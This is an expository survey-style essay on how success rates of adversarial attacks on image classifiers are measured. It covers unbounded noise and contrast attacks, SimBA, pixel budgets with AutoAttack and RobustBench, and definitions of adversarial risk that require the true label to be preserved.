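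## How noise, contrast loss and simple query attacks reach full success

DeepFool and universal perturbations rely on a network's gradients. Cruder attacks add random noise to a picture, blur it or fade it to grey, and check only whether the label has changed. If their strength is not limited, each succeeds on nearly every picture, because enough noise, blur or fading destroys the picture's content.

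### Raising the strength until the label changes

Each of these attacks has one setting for its strength.

| Attack | What the strength controls | What remains at full strength |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform noise | the size of the random number added to each pixel value | random values with almost no trace of the picture |
| Salt-and-pepper noise | the share of pixels that turn black or white | random black and white dots |
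| Gaussian blur | the size of the area that each pixel blends with | roughly one flat colour, the picture's average |
| Contrast reduction | how far each value moves towards mid-grey | a grey square |

Rauber, Brendel and Bethge (2017) describe *Foolbox*, an open-source toolbox that contains all four attacks, along with DeepFool and other published ones. For each of the four, the toolbox runs a line search for the lowest strength that changes the label, without requiring the user to set a limit. By default, any label other than the original counts as a success. These four attacks need only the model's label, not its confidences or gradients.

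Contrast reduction shows why such a search almost never fails. At full strength, every picture becomes the same grey square, and the classifier gives that square a single label, say "viaduct". The attack therefore succeeds on every picture that started with another label. It can fail only on pictures first labelled "viaduct", and some of those will change label at an intermediate strength. ImageNet's validation set has 50 pictures per class, so the attack can fail on at most 50 correctly labelled pictures out of 50,000. For a reasonably accurate network, the attack success rate is therefore about 99.9% or higher.

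How much of the picture is left when the label changes depends on the classifier. A fragile network changes its label while the noise is still faint and the photograph clear. A network that copes with noise as well as people do keeps the right label until people can't name the object either, so every successful attack on it destroys the image. The success rate is close to 100% for both networks. In *Adversarial attacks hidden in plain sight*, Göpfert, Artelt and colleagues (2020) observe that some defences force attackers to make larger changes, which leave visible traces. They also note that contrast reduction merely corrupts a picture until its classification changes.

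Random noise usually has to be much larger than a perturbation that follows the gradient. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) reports a large gap between the two on real data. In a picture with n values, a random perturbation of length L typically moves the picture only about L/√n towards a given flat boundary, because most of the movement is parallel to the boundary. For a 224 by 224 colour picture, √n is about 388. DeepFool's average perturbation on GoogLeNet had a length of about 0.37 on the 0–1 scale. Random noise would need a length of about 144 to move the picture as far towards the boundary, which is 0.37 per value, or 95 steps out of 255. Noise that strong would obscure much of an ordinary photograph. This estimate is probably too high for real networks, because their boundaries curve and the noise can succeed by reaching any of 999 wrong labels.

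Rauber and colleagues measure a model's robustness by the average size of the smallest perturbation that changes the label, not by the success rate. They recommend running as many attacks as possible and keeping the smallest perturbation that any of them finds. A destroyed image then rarely affects the score, because a gradient attack will usually have found a much smaller change. But in the version of Foolbox they describe, an attack returns only the altered picture by default, and users must request the full record to see how large the change was. Someone who runs only the noise attack and counts changed labels will get a success rate near 100%, with no warning that the changes were large. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, advise researchers to report the distortion of attacks with no size limit instead of their success rate, which should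 always be 100%.

### The grey square

Even an attack with a fixed budget can erase every picture if the budget is large enough. When pixel values run from 0 to 1, an attack with an L-infinity budget of 0.5 can turn any picture into a solid grey square, because no value is more than 0.5 away from mid-grey. Carlini and colleagues conclude that no classifier can beat random guessing at this budget, so any paper that reports a higher accuracy must contain a mistake.

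The classifier receives exactly the same input whether the original showed an arctic fox or a viaduct, so it must assign both the same label. That label is correct for at most one class. If all classes are equally common, accuracy can't exceed 10% on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, or 0.1% on ImageNet. Otherwise, the ceiling is the share of the most common class.

Turning every image into the same grey square reduces accuracy to chance, because the classifier is still right about images from whichever class it assigns to the square. The attacker can lower accuracy further by turning those images into a different picture within the budget that the classifier mislabels. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) accordingly expects an unlimited attack to bring accuracy down to 0%.

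Smaller budgets remove part of the contrast. If an attack moves each value towards 0.5 by up to ε, all values within ε of 0.5 become mid-grey, and the difference between black and white shrinks from 1 to 1 − 2ε. With a budget of 8/255, only values between about 0.47 and 0.53 become mid-grey, and a photograph looks slightly faded. With 0.3, the default for several attacks in the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, everything between 0.2 and 0.8 becomes the same grey, so only the darkest and brightest parts of a photograph would still stand out.

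A handwritten digit stays easy to read after the same treatment, because its black background rises only to 0.3 and its white strokes fall only to 0.7. Random noise of up to 0.3 can't make black and white overlap either. Carlini and colleagues write that people can often still read MNIST digits when the noise has an L-infinity norm of 0.3, while noise of 0.2 makes most CIFAR-10 pictures "completely unrecognizable". They offer this as guidance and do not report a test with viewers.

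### SimBA and the size of many small steps

Many online services hide their network but return labels with confidence scores. Guo, Gardner and colleagues (2019), in *Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, designed an attack called SimBA for this situation. It starts from the original picture and repeats four steps:

1. Pick at random a direction that the attack has not tried yet. In the simplest version, a direction is one colour value of one pixel.
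2. Add a step of size ε in that direction and query the classifier. If its confidence in the true label falls, keep the step.
3. If it doesn't fall, subtract the step instead, and keep that change if the confidence falls. If neither works, drop the direction.
4. Stop if the true label is no longer the top label. Otherwise, return to step 1.

Each update takes between 1.4 and 1.5 queries on average. The attack doesn't need to find the best directions, because most of them help a little. In one test on ResNet-50, a common ImageNet network, 73% of single-pixel directions lowered the confidence when added or subtracted. The share was 98% for SimBA-DCT, a second version that uses smooth wave patterns across the whole picture.

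All the directions are perpendicular to each other and have length 1, so Pythagoras's theorem gives the size of the total. The squared lengths of the steps add up, and after T steps the perturbation δ satisfies

‖δ‖₂ ≤ ε√T

The two sides are equal if the attack keeps a step at every iteration. *Revisiting Adversarial Perception Attacks and Defense Methods on Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) says this bound ensures controlled growth. But the bound rises with every step, so it protects the picture only if the researcher chooses ε and T to suit the picture's size. Guo and colleagues note that a larger ε saves queries but increases the norm. Halving ε allows four times as many steps for the same norm.

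For attacks that accept any wrong label, "Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks" uses at most 10,000 steps of 0.2, which limits the norm of the total change to 0.2 × √10,000 = 20. On the 0–1 scale, a norm of 20 spread evenly over a 224 by 224 colour picture moves each value by about 0.052, or 13/255. The single-pixel version instead changes at most 10,000 of the 150,528 values, less than 7%, by 0.2 (51/255) each. The result is a photograph with scattered coloured specks, whose subject most people could probably still name. Fading a picture to grey takes a norm of about 97 if its values typically lie 0.25 from mid-grey.

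The same settings allow far more damage on a CIFAR-10 picture, which has only 3,072 values. SimBA could change all of them by 0.2 before it ran out of directions to try. Carlini and colleagues consider most CIFAR-10 pictures unrecognisable at that noise level.

In the experiments, SimBA stopped long before it reached these bounds. Guo and colleagues attacked ResNet-50 on 1,000 ImageNet pictures that the network classified correctly before the attack. They ran some of the rival attacks themselves and took the figures for others from earlier papers.

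| Attack | What it sees | Average queries | Average L2 norm | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary attack | label only | 123,407 | 5.98 | 100% |
| Low-frequency boundary attack | label only | 30,000 | 6.34 | 100% |
| QL-attack | confidences | 28,174 | 8.27 | 85.4% |
| Bandits-TD | confidences | 5,251 | 5.00 | 80.5% |
| SimBA | confidences | 1,665 | 3.98 | 98.6% |
| SimBA-DCT | confidences | 1,283 | 3.06 | 97.8% |

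A norm of 3.98 corresponds to about 400 steps of 0.2, or a change of 2.6/255 per value if spread evenly. On CIFAR-10, SimBA succeeded on every picture with an average norm of 2.04, about a fifth of the maximum it could have reached. These changes are small, so SimBA's high success rate at these settings does not come from destroying the pictures.

The median number of queries for SimBA on ImageNet was 944 and the average was 1,665, so a minority of pictures needed far more queries than the rest. On the network Inception-v3, some pictures took more than 10,000. More queries generally mean more steps and a larger perturbation, so the pictures that need the most queries tend to end up the most damaged.

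Both boundary attacks in the table reach 100% for a different reason. They start with a perturbation so large that misclassification is certain, then shrink it while keeping the wrong label. They have succeeded before the shrinking starts, and the later queries only reduce the distortion. If the attacker stops early, the success rate is still 100%, but the picture may be badly distorted.

Guo and colleagues limited the perturbation size when they compared two attacks on Google Cloud Vision, a commercial service that lists the concepts it finds in a picture. Without a limit, the low-frequency boundary attack's success rate would have been uninformative, so they counted that attack as successful only if its perturbation was no larger than the largest in any successful SimBA run. After 5,000 queries per picture, SimBA had removed the top three concepts from the service's list for about 70% of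 50 pictures, and the boundary attack had done so for only 25%.

In *Unmasking the Vulnerabilities of Deep Learning Models*, Juraev, Abuhamad and colleagues ran SimBA with a larger step size of 0.5 and a limit of 6,000 steps. On the 0–1 scale, that allows a change with a norm of up to about 38.7, or 25/255 per value. They measured the damage as one minus SSIM, a similarity score that equals 1 when two pictures are identical. The average damage ranged from 0.021 to 0.050 across eight ImageNet networks, so most pictures probably stayed readable. But the standard deviation was at least about as large as the average on every network, and much larger on the least resistant one, so some pictures changed far more than the average suggests.

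Their airship example shows how much the distortion can vary between successful attacks. They attacked the same photograph on three networks with HopSkipJump, another attack that needs only the predicted labels. The damage was 0.084 on ResNet-18 (new label "tiger shark"), 0.163 on ResNet-50 ("trilobite") and 0.286 on ResNet-152 ("sea cucumber").

Visible damage doesn't guarantee success either. *Red-Teaming Segment Anything Model* (2024) tested SimBA on a model that outlines objects instead of naming them. SimBA changed the images more visibly than a rival black-box attack and did somewhat better, but neither attack succeeded.

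### Checkerboards and the two causes of error

Some perturbations need no queries. Zhang, Benz and colleagues, in *Data-free Universal Adversarial Perturbation and Black-box Attack*, added simple repeated patterns to ImageNet pictures and measured how often eight networks still gave the right label. They ran each test on the original photographs and on two versions with fine detail removed. One version used a Fourier transform, which splits a picture into coarse and fine patterns, and the other used singular value decomposition. The added pattern and the removed detail together could change no pixel value by more than 0.1, or about 25/255. The table gives results for the original photographs and the Fourier version. Singular value decomposition gave averages within about 3 percentage points of the Fourier ones.

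| Pattern | Average accuracy | Average accuracy with fine detail removed |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform noise | 67.3% | 48.1% |
| Horizontal lines | 35.9% | 33.1% |
| Vertical lines | 32.3% | 28.4% |
| Checkerboard | 25.3% | 20.8% |

The plain checkerboard lowered average accuracy more than the strongest earlier method in the comparison, which trains a substitute network on a small number of pictures and left average accuracy at 31.2%. The checkerboard's effect varied widely between networks, with accuracy falling to 2.3% on MobileNet v2 but only to 50.5% on SENet.

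A checkerboard moves every value by the full 0.1, while noise drawn evenly between −0.1 and 0.1 moves a typical value by about 0.058, so some of the gap between them may come from the size of the change. The arrangement of the change also matters, because accuracy differed by more than 10 percentage points between horizontal lines and the checkerboard, which are equally large changes.

A classifier can fail on an altered picture because the attack exploits a weakness of the model, or because the picture no longer contains the information needed to label it. The checkerboard exploits a weakness. At this strength, people can generally see the object through the pattern, and anyone who knew the pattern could subtract it and recover the photograph, apart from values that it had pushed past black or white. The grey square leaves nothing to recover, so a better classifier would fail too.

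Nobody can subtract random noise from a picture without knowing the noise, but averaging neighbouring pixels cancels much of it. Averaging over a block of 10 by 10 pixels shrinks the noise about tenfold, so large shapes survive while faint texture disappears. A CIFAR-10 picture is only 32 pixels wide and has few pixels to average over, which would explain why noise ruins it sooner than a large photograph. When Zhang and colleagues removed fine detail with the Fourier transform before adding noise, accuracy fell by another 19 percentage points. That step removes information, but people can usually still name a slightly softened photograph, so much of the extra error probably comes from weaknesses in the networks.

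The labels a network returns aren't enough to tell whether an attack exploited the model or destroyed the pictures. On the network VGG16, a universal perturbation limited to 10/255 changed 97.4% of labels and caused 90.1% of all pictures to be labelled "brain coral". Random noise of unstated strength changed 42.7% of labels, and only 0.1% of pictures were labelled "brain coral". But a single favoured label doesn't prove that an attack exploits the model, because fading every picture to the same grey square destroys the content and also produces a single label.

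## The view that success within a fixed pixel budget is enough

A researcher can't tell from labels alone whether an attack destroyed a picture, but she can try to rule out destroyed pictures in advance. She sets a pixel budget small enough that no change within it should alter what a picture shows, and counts a wrong label as a success only if the attack stayed within that budget. This keeps destroyed pictures out of the score without anyone having to look at them. When Carlini and colleagues reviewed the field in 2019, most defences assumed an attacker who could make only small changes of this kind.

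### What a budget makes possible

Carlini and colleagues want claims about a defence to be refutable. "This classifier withstands attacks" is trivially false, because an attacker without limits can replace the whole photograph. Suppose instead the claim is that a classifier labels 70% of its test pictures correctly whatever an attacker does, as long as no pixel value changes by more than 8/255. One set of altered pictures can refute that claim, and anyone can check by subtracting the originals that the pictures kept to the limit.

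Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, call the percentage in such a claim the robust accuracy:

robust accuracy at ε = (number of pictures with f(x + r) = y for every r of norm at most ε) / N

The word "every" makes this a worst-case measure, which random testing can't establish. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a failure triggered by one random change in a billion. A million random tries have just under a 0.1% chance of finding it, whereas an attack searches for it directly. But a worst-case search needs a limit on how much the picture can change, because without one the worst case is always a picture with no content left.

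An exact boundary also permits proofs. Computing robust accuracy exactly is NP-hard even for very small networks, so no known method does it quickly in general. An attack gives an upper limit on robust accuracy, since it may miss some perturbations that work. A certified method gives a lower limit by proving, picture by picture, that no perturbation within the budget can change the label. For one small CIFAR-10 network on the RobustBench leaderboard, the proven figure at 8/255 is 32.24% and the figure under attack is 32.64%, so the true value lies within a range of 40 pictures out of 10,000. The set of "all pictures that people can still recognise" is not defined precisely enough for such a proof.

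The network in this case gave up much of its accuracy, and labels only 44.73% of unaltered pictures correctly. Carlini and colleagues add that a proof covers only the pictures it was run on.

They also concede that norm limits match real attackers poorly. Someone disguising a malicious program, for example, has to keep the program working but needn't keep the change small. They defend the limits by arguing that a classifier that fails against small perturbations will almost certainly fail against realistic attackers too. Anyone who is free to make large changes can usually make small ones.

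Croce and colleagues call robustness to small perturbations necessary but not sufficient. In the documentation for their software, they test an ordinary network and three networks that resist small perturbations on 1,000 CIFAR-10 pictures covered in heavy artificial fog. The ordinary network gets 74.4% right, and the other three get between 22.0% and 38.8%.

The budget also determines which results count against a defence. If its designers claim resistance up to an L2 norm of 1.5, Carlini and colleagues would not count pictures with an L-infinity change of just under 0.1 as a break, although they consider such pictures useful to know about. Changing every value in a CIFAR-10 picture by 0.1 gives an L2 norm of about 5.5, far above the claimed 1.5. By the same rule, a photograph that noise has reduced to static does not count against a classifier whose designers claimed resistance up to 8/255.

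### AutoAttack and RobustBench

RobustBench is a public leaderboard that applies this view to hundreds of networks. Its standard test, AutoAttack, runs four attacks in a fixed order with no settings for the user to tune:

1. Auto-PGD, a version of projected gradient descent that adjusts its own step size, with the usual training loss.
2. Auto-PGD again, but aimed at the gaps between the raw scores, in a form that does not change if a network multiplies all its scores by a constant.
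3. FAB, a minimum-norm attack.
4. Square Attack, which uses no gradients.

Each attack runs only on the pictures where earlier attacks failed to fool the classifier, so the result is the worst case for each picture. Goodfellow (2018), in *New CleverHans Feature*, explains why this is better than reporting only the most successful attack. If ten attacks each fool the classifier on a different tenth of the pictures, each has a success rate of 10%, but an attacker who tries all ten succeeds on every picture.

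The budgets are 8/255 (L-infinity) or 0.5 (L2) for CIFAR-10 and for CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes, and 4/255 for ImageNet. Croce and colleagues take them from earlier work, where researchers chose them so that the true label should stay the same. The view that success within the budget is enough depends entirely on the assumption that people would still give the image the same label, which RobustBench doesn't test on viewers.

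The table gives the best model for each budget. The two rows at 8/255 come from the RobustBench leaderboard as of April 2026, which lists CIFAR-100 separately. The other two rows come from RobustBench's downloadable models as of May 2026, which omit a few leaderboard entries. The last column comes from *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), which averaged AutoAttack results over 186 robust models.

| Pictures | Budget | Best model, unaltered pictures | Best model, under attack | Average of robust models, under attack |
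|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255, L-infinity | 93.68% | 73.71% | 53.44% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.5, L2 | 95.54% | 84.97% | 76.36% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255, L-infinity | 75.22% | 42.66% | 32.12% |
| ImageNet | 4/255, L-infinity | 78.62% | 59.68% | 46.69% |

For the CIFAR-10 model in the first row, the attack success rate is (93.68 − 73.71) / 93.68, or about 21%. An ordinary network with 94.78% accuracy on unaltered pictures drops to 0% at the same budget. If the budget does keep the pictures intact, all of the errors behind that 0% are failures of the network.

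A reduced version of the test also gives similar results with less compute. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* reports a 2026 comparison that ran three of the four attacks on a quarter of the test pictures and got accuracies only about 0.5% above the leaderboard's. At the end of a run, AutoAttack prints the largest change it made to any value, so a user can see at once if the limit was on the wrong scale. In the documentation's example, this value is 0.03137, which is 8/255.

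AutoAttack can miss perturbations. The second-ranked CIFAR-10 model scores 75.28% under AutoAttack, and Bunzel describes it as the most robust on that basis. But an adaptive attack, built for that defence, lowers its score to 73.10%, below the leader's. A lower-ranked defence falls from 18.50% to 7.40%. To limit such errors, Croce and colleagues exclude networks that have zero gradients, give random answers, or run their own optimisation on each picture. They also raise a flag when AutoAttack's result looks unreliable.

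Looking at the pictures would not have caught any of these errors, because the altered pictures were within the budget both times and the second search was better. Supporters of the view can fairly say that weak attacks are the more common problem in research on defences. Carlini and colleagues complain that other researchers quickly refute most proposed defences, and the usual reason is that the original attacks were too weak.

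### Accuracy at every budget

Two classifiers that perform similarly at a budget of 8/255 may differ a great deal at 16/255, so Carlini and colleagues advise researchers to plot accuracy against the budget. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports AutoAttack results on CIFAR-10 that show why. The networks all use the PreActResNet-18 design and were trained on attacked images, one group with projected gradient descent and the other with FreeAT, which takes less computation.

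| Training | 8/255 | 12/255 | 16/255 | 32/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Projected gradient descent | 46.95% | 33.30% | 22.29% | 11.48% |
| FreeAT | 40.23% | 28.04% | 0.00% | 0.00% |

At 8/255 the two methods are less than 7 points apart. At 16/255 one has collapsed completely, which nobody would guess from the first column. By 32/255 the better method is barely above the 10% expected from guessing among ten classes.

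Such a curve also reveals mistakes in the attack. A larger budget includes every perturbation that a smaller one allows, so the success rate should never fall as the budget grows. At a large enough budget, accuracy should fall to chance, since the attack can turn every image grey. On MNIST, the median L2 distance from a digit to the nearest image of a different digit is less than 9. An attacker could swap one for the other, so any claim that fooling a classifier takes a median perturbation of 9 or more must be wrong.

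Carlini and colleagues want the curve extended until the attack succeeds on every picture. With no pixel limit, success must reach 100%, "even if only by switching the input" to a real example of another class. Reaching 100% is therefore no evidence about the classifier, but a lower rate means the attack is being applied incorrectly. For instance, the network's gradients may be too flat to follow, or the attack may have stopped too early.

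On this view, destroyed images serve only to check that the attack program works. A picture of static that the model labels "viaduct" shows that the program can push an input across a decision boundary when the size of the change is unlimited. It would be a mistake to count the image as a weakness of the model, but the test that produced it is still worth keeping.

Random noise can also help check an attack. Carlini and colleagues suggest trying 10,000 or more random perturbations of the permitted size on each picture. These should succeed less often than an attack that uses the network's gradients. If noise fools the classifier on a picture where the gradient-based attack failed, that attack needs fixing.

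### One overall rate, two very different attacks

A minimum-norm attack such as DeepFool has no budget, so its overall success rate has the same defect as the unlimited test. But it returns a distance for every picture, and that is enough to draw the whole curve from a single run. The researcher sorts the pictures by distance and, for each limit t, computes

success within t = (number of correctly labelled pictures that the attack turns with a norm of at most t) / (number of correctly labelled pictures)

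A fixed-budget attack needs a new run for each limit, or a search for the right limit on each picture.

In an invented example, two minimum-norm attacks run on the same 1,000 pictures, all of which the classifier originally labelled correctly. Each attack changes the label on 990 of them.

| Largest change to any value | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| up to 4/255 | 68% | 4% |
| up to 8/255 | 90% | 15% |
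| up to 16/255 | 96% | 31% |
| up to 32/255 | 98% | 52% |
| no limit | 99% | 99% |

If a paper reported only the last row, the attacks would look equally good. Within 8/255, A fools the classifier on 900 pictures and B on 150. B needed more than 32/255 for 470 of its pictures, and some of those may be destroyed. On the fixed-budget view, nobody has to find out which, because a benchmark at 8/255 counts none of them as successes.

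B's 150 pictures are still worth keeping, because if any of them are among the 100 that A missed within 8/255, the worst-case success rate against this classifier is above 90%. The 10 pictures that each attack failed on also need an explanation, since an unlimited attack should never fail.

Carlini and colleagues recommend reporting the mean or median distance if there is room for only one number. *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation* (2019) uses the median for its L2 comparisons. It reports an attack that succeeds on nearly every picture, with perturbations up to one or two orders of magnitude smaller than those of rival attacks in some norms. Success rates alone would not have shown that difference wherever the rivals also succeeded.

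The median is also insensitive to the largest perturbations. Attack A's median is below 4/255, and it would be the same if the 400 hardest pictures had come out as pure static. The mean would change, but a few enormous perturbations can raise it as much as a moderate increase across all pictures. The full curve avoids both problems.

### Budgets that don't mean the same thing

A fixed budget makes results comparable only if everyone sets it sensibly and measures it in the same way. DEEPSEC, a benchmark by Ling and colleagues, tested many combinations of attacks and defences. According to Croce and colleagues, Nicholas Carlini objected that it averaged over attacks instead of taking the worst case, tested defences against kinds of perturbation that their training had not covered, and used excessively large perturbations.

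The last objection is the relevant one for destroyed images, because a misclassification rate obtained with such perturbations is not enough to describe the attack.

Research on object detectors, which draw a box around each object in a picture and label it, shows how loosely people can use the same symbol. Winter, Martini and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness and Adversarial Training Strategies for Object Detection*, compared what ε means in published attacks:

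- In EBAD, ε is a strict L-infinity limit on the finished perturbation.
- In CAA, it limits each step of the optimisation, not the total.
- In OSFD, a setting of ε = 5 produced pictures with an L-infinity change of 7.

The second usage, in which ε limits each step, could mislead readers the most. If each step may change a value by 5 out of 255, ten steps in the same direction change it by 50, but a reader who takes ε = 5 for the total would expect a nearly invisible change. The definition of success also varies. One attack is counted as successful if the detector gives the victim object the intended label in a box that overlaps the true one by more than 0.3, while another uses a threshold of 0.5 and also requires a minimum confidence. Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues (2024) judged in *A Survey and Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks for Object Detection* that a fair comparison from published papers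 alone was difficult because the papers differ in their models, data sets, metrics and settings.

These problems don't refute the fixed-budget view, because they can be fixed by subtracting the original from the finished picture and reporting the norm of the difference. RobustBench tracks budgets in that much detail, and its notes mark the entries that used 0.031 (about 7.9/255) instead of 8/255. But Winter and colleagues don't think consistent reporting is enough. They doubt that the L-infinity norm reflects what people notice, and their benchmark measures how much each attack changes the picture using the L2 norm and LPIPS, a similarity score that compares two pictures using a neural network's internal features.

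## The view that only images people can still label should count

A pixel budget keeps destroyed images out of the score indirectly, by limiting the size of the change. Some researchers would rather check the content directly, and count an altered image against a classifier only if people can still label it and the classifier gives a different label.

On this view, a classifier makes an error only when a right answer exists and it gives a different one. If an attack turns a photograph of an arctic fox into static, none of ImageNet's 1,000 labels is right, so "radio" is no worse an answer than "arctic fox". The classifier can't decline to answer, because it returns one of the 1,000 labels for any input. By the same reasoning, if an attack redraws a 3 as an 8, the classifier should change its answer to 8.

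An attacker with a large enough budget could reach a 100% fooling rate even against a perfect classifier, one that agrees with people about every possible picture, by swapping each picture for one of another class. The classifier would label every new picture correctly, but each label would count as an error because it differs from the original picture's label, so the fooling rate would not measure the classifier's faults.

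### Four definitions of a successful attack

Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, give names to the three comparisons that Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues also review, in which f is the classifier's label and c the true label. Each risk is the share of pictures x for which some altered picture x′ within distance ε meets a condition:

- prediction-change risk: f(x′) ≠ f(x)
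- corrupted-instance risk: f(x′) ≠ c(x)
- error-region risk: f(x′) ≠ c(x′)

The prediction-change risk is the fooling rate of an attacker who always finds a perturbation that works if one exists. The corrupted-instance risk is one minus the robust accuracy that RobustBench estimates. Only the error-region risk uses the true label of the altered picture, and Diochnos and colleagues adopt it as their default. A perfect classifier has zero error-region risk at any ε, but its risk under the other two definitions can be high.

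*Revisiting Adversarial Risk* (Suggala, Prasad and colleagues, 2018) adds a stricter condition. It measures a classifier f against a reference classifier g, which for pictures is human vision. A perturbation within ε that changes a picture x into x′ is adversarial only if f(x) = g(x), g(x′) = g(x) and f(x′) ≠ g(x). This means that f labels the original picture correctly, people give the changed picture the same label as the original, and f gives it a different one.

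Take a handwritten 3 that the classifier labels correctly, and suppose that an attack leaves it in one of five states.

| What people now read | Classifier's new label | Prediction change | Corrupted instance | Error region | Label-preserving (Suggala and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | success | success | success | success |
| 8 | 8 | success | success | no | no |
| 8 | 3 | no | no | success | no |
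| 8 | 5 | success | success | success | no |
| nothing | 8 | success | success | undefined | no |

All four definitions agree only when people still see a 3. When people see an 8 instead, the first two definitions wrongly count "8" as a classifier error and "3" as a correct answer.

The two stricter definitions differ in the fourth row. Diochnos and colleagues describe the label-preserving definition as requiring that the new prediction match neither the old true label nor the new one. With two classes, the case Suggala and colleagues analyse, this can happen only if the true label stays the same. With ten digits, it can also happen when a 3 becomes an 8, because "5" is wrong for both.

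Wang, Enoch and Kim (2022), in *Semantic Preserving Adversarial Attack Generation with Autoencoder and Genetic Algorithm*, compress a picture with a neural network, alter the compressed version and expand it again, hoping to keep the content intact. One handwritten 9 lost its upper part and came out looking like a 4. The change was small and the classifier mislabelled the digit, but they say it should count as an invalid attack. That 9 is among the first six digits of the MNIST training set, and they report 100% success on the first 100 digits, so their success rate apparently includes it.

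The prediction-change definition can also make a bad classifier look robust. Diochnos and colleagues show this with simple rules that answer "yes" to a string of random bits only if certain bits are all 1. Suppose the true rule depends on one bit, while the learned rule requires that bit and 19 others. The learned rule answers "no" to almost every string, and changing its answer takes about ten bit flips on average. But the right answer is "yes" whenever the one relevant bit is 1, so the learned rule is already wrong on about half of all strings. For nearly all the others, flipping that one bit produces an error.

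The error-region definition doesn't eliminate attacks either. Diochnos and colleagues calculate that if a classifier is wrong on 1% of random n-bit strings, an attacker who can flip about 1.17√n bits, or about 117 bits when n is 10,000, can reach an error from half of all the strings. They caution that such bounds don't cover data like photographs.

### Pictures without a right answer

The formulas work badly for destroyed images, which the last row of the table covers, because c and g return a label for every input, including static. If researchers made people choose a digit for a destroyed picture, some would pick the original digit by luck, and the picture would seem to have kept its label.

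*Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models* (2018) defines the human judge only on images that look realistic to people, so an image outside that set can't be an adversarial example, whatever the classifier returns. *Adaptive Generation of Unrestricted Adversarial Inputs* (2019) widens the set to every input with a recognisable class, which includes a crude but legible digit but not static. The wider set is better for excluding destroyed images, because an attack can make a photograph look unrealistic while anyone can still name what is in it.

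Diochnos and colleagues raise another possibility, which is that "I do not know" is a plausible answer to pictures made to confuse people who have little time to look. They connect this answer with older learning theory in which the teacher may decline to label an example. If a classifier could also give that answer, labelling static "viaduct" with high confidence would be an error. It would be evidence that the classifier failed to notice that the picture shows nothing, but not that it confuses foxes with viaducts.

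Under this view, a budget can still serve as an estimate wherever the proximity assumption holds. Diochnos and colleagues separate the definition of an error from the methods used to estimate it, and accept that the other two definitions can serve as approximations when nobody knows the altered picture's true label.

### What goes wrong when the label is assumed to stay put

Several theoretical papers had argued that a classifier can't be both highly accurate and highly robust. Suggala and colleagues attribute this conflict to the usual definition of robustness. If two pictures with different true labels lie closer together than ε, an accurate classifier has to change its answer somewhere between them, and the usual definition counts that correct change as a failure.

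They prove that the conflict disappears under their definition. If the reference classifier is as accurate as possible, training for both low ordinary error and low label-preserving risk produces an equally accurate classifier. The proof assumes unlimited data and an unrestricted choice of classifier. They also prove that training linear classifiers for accuracy alone can leave them fragile, using simple artificial data.

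Under the usual definition, the same result needs a margin condition: no picture may lie within ε of one with a different true label. Suggala and colleagues illustrate this condition with points in two squares, each 1 unit from the line midway between them. In each square 30% of the points have the minority label, so no classifier can have an error below 30%. Training for robustness kept the error at 30% for every ε up to 1. For larger ε the error could rise, because training then required the same answer on both sides of the line.

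Whether real pictures meet the condition is an empirical question. Suggala and colleagues cite a study with human viewers suggesting that CIFAR-10 does not meet it at an L-infinity change of 0.1, and they consider the question open for the smaller changes in common use.

Training results at very large budgets fit the argument, though not perfectly. Sharma and Chen (2017), in *Attacking the Madry Defense Model with L1-Based Adversarial Examples*, trained a digit classifier against projected gradient descent (PGD) at budgets from 0.1 to 1.0. At 0.3 it labelled 98.16% of unaltered digits correctly. From 0.4 upwards its accuracy was 10% to 11%, about what a classifier gets by giving every digit the same label. At 0.5 and above, no classifier can resist the attack, because it can turn any digit into the same grey square. At 0.4 some contrast remains, so the low accuracy there is probably due more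 to the training method than to the pictures.

### The elastic-net attack

The best evidence on how much the choice of definition matters in practice involves the elastic-net attack, which Chen, Sharma and colleagues (2017), in *EAD*, designed to concentrate its changes on few pixels. It measures part of the change with the L1 norm, the sum of the sizes of all the changes:

‖r‖₁ = |r₁| + |r₂| + … + |rₙ|

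The attack looks for the altered picture x′ = x + r that minimises

a · loss(x′) + β‖r‖₁ + ‖r‖₂²

while keeping every pixel value between 0 and 1. The loss is high while the classifier still prefers the original label and falls as a wrong label overtakes it. The weight a sets how much fooling the classifier matters compared with keeping the change small. With β = 0 this is the Carlini–Wagner attack.

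After each step along the gradient, the attack compares every pixel value with its original. If the two differ by β or less, it restores the original value. Otherwise, it moves the value β closer to the original. This removes many small changes and leaves a few large ones.

On undefended networks, the attack reached 100% success on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet with a randomly chosen wrong label as the target. On ImageNet, the version that minimises the L1 norm had an average L1 norm of 40.9, compared with 232.2 for the Carlini–Wagner attack, but its largest change to any value was 0.293, compared with 0.03. Chen and colleagues describe the altered pictures as visually indistinguishable from the originals.

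However, the attack has no distortion budget, and its search for the weight a can remove the protection the penalties offer. The search starts at 0.001 and multiplies a by ten until the attack fools the classifier, then tries values between the largest that failed and the smallest that worked. With the usual nine rounds, a can reach 100,000 on a picture that is hard to attack. The two penalties then have almost no effect, and the only firm limit is that no pixel can go below black or above white. The attack keeps the least distorted of its successful images, but for such a picture even that one may be illegible.

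Sharma and Chen later used the elastic-net attack against a well-known defended digit classifier and viewed the resulting images favourably. They computed examples on three undefended networks and checked whether these also fooled the defended one. The elastic-net attack succeeded on 99.6% of digits with an average L1 norm of 57.7. PGD succeeded on 99.9%, but it needed a budget of 0.8 and had an average L1 norm of 270.5. They call the PGD examples "less adversarial in nature" because of the visible damage, a reason close to the validity argument. In one series, PGD seemed to turn a 1 into a 3 as the budget grew, though they found it hard to be sure.

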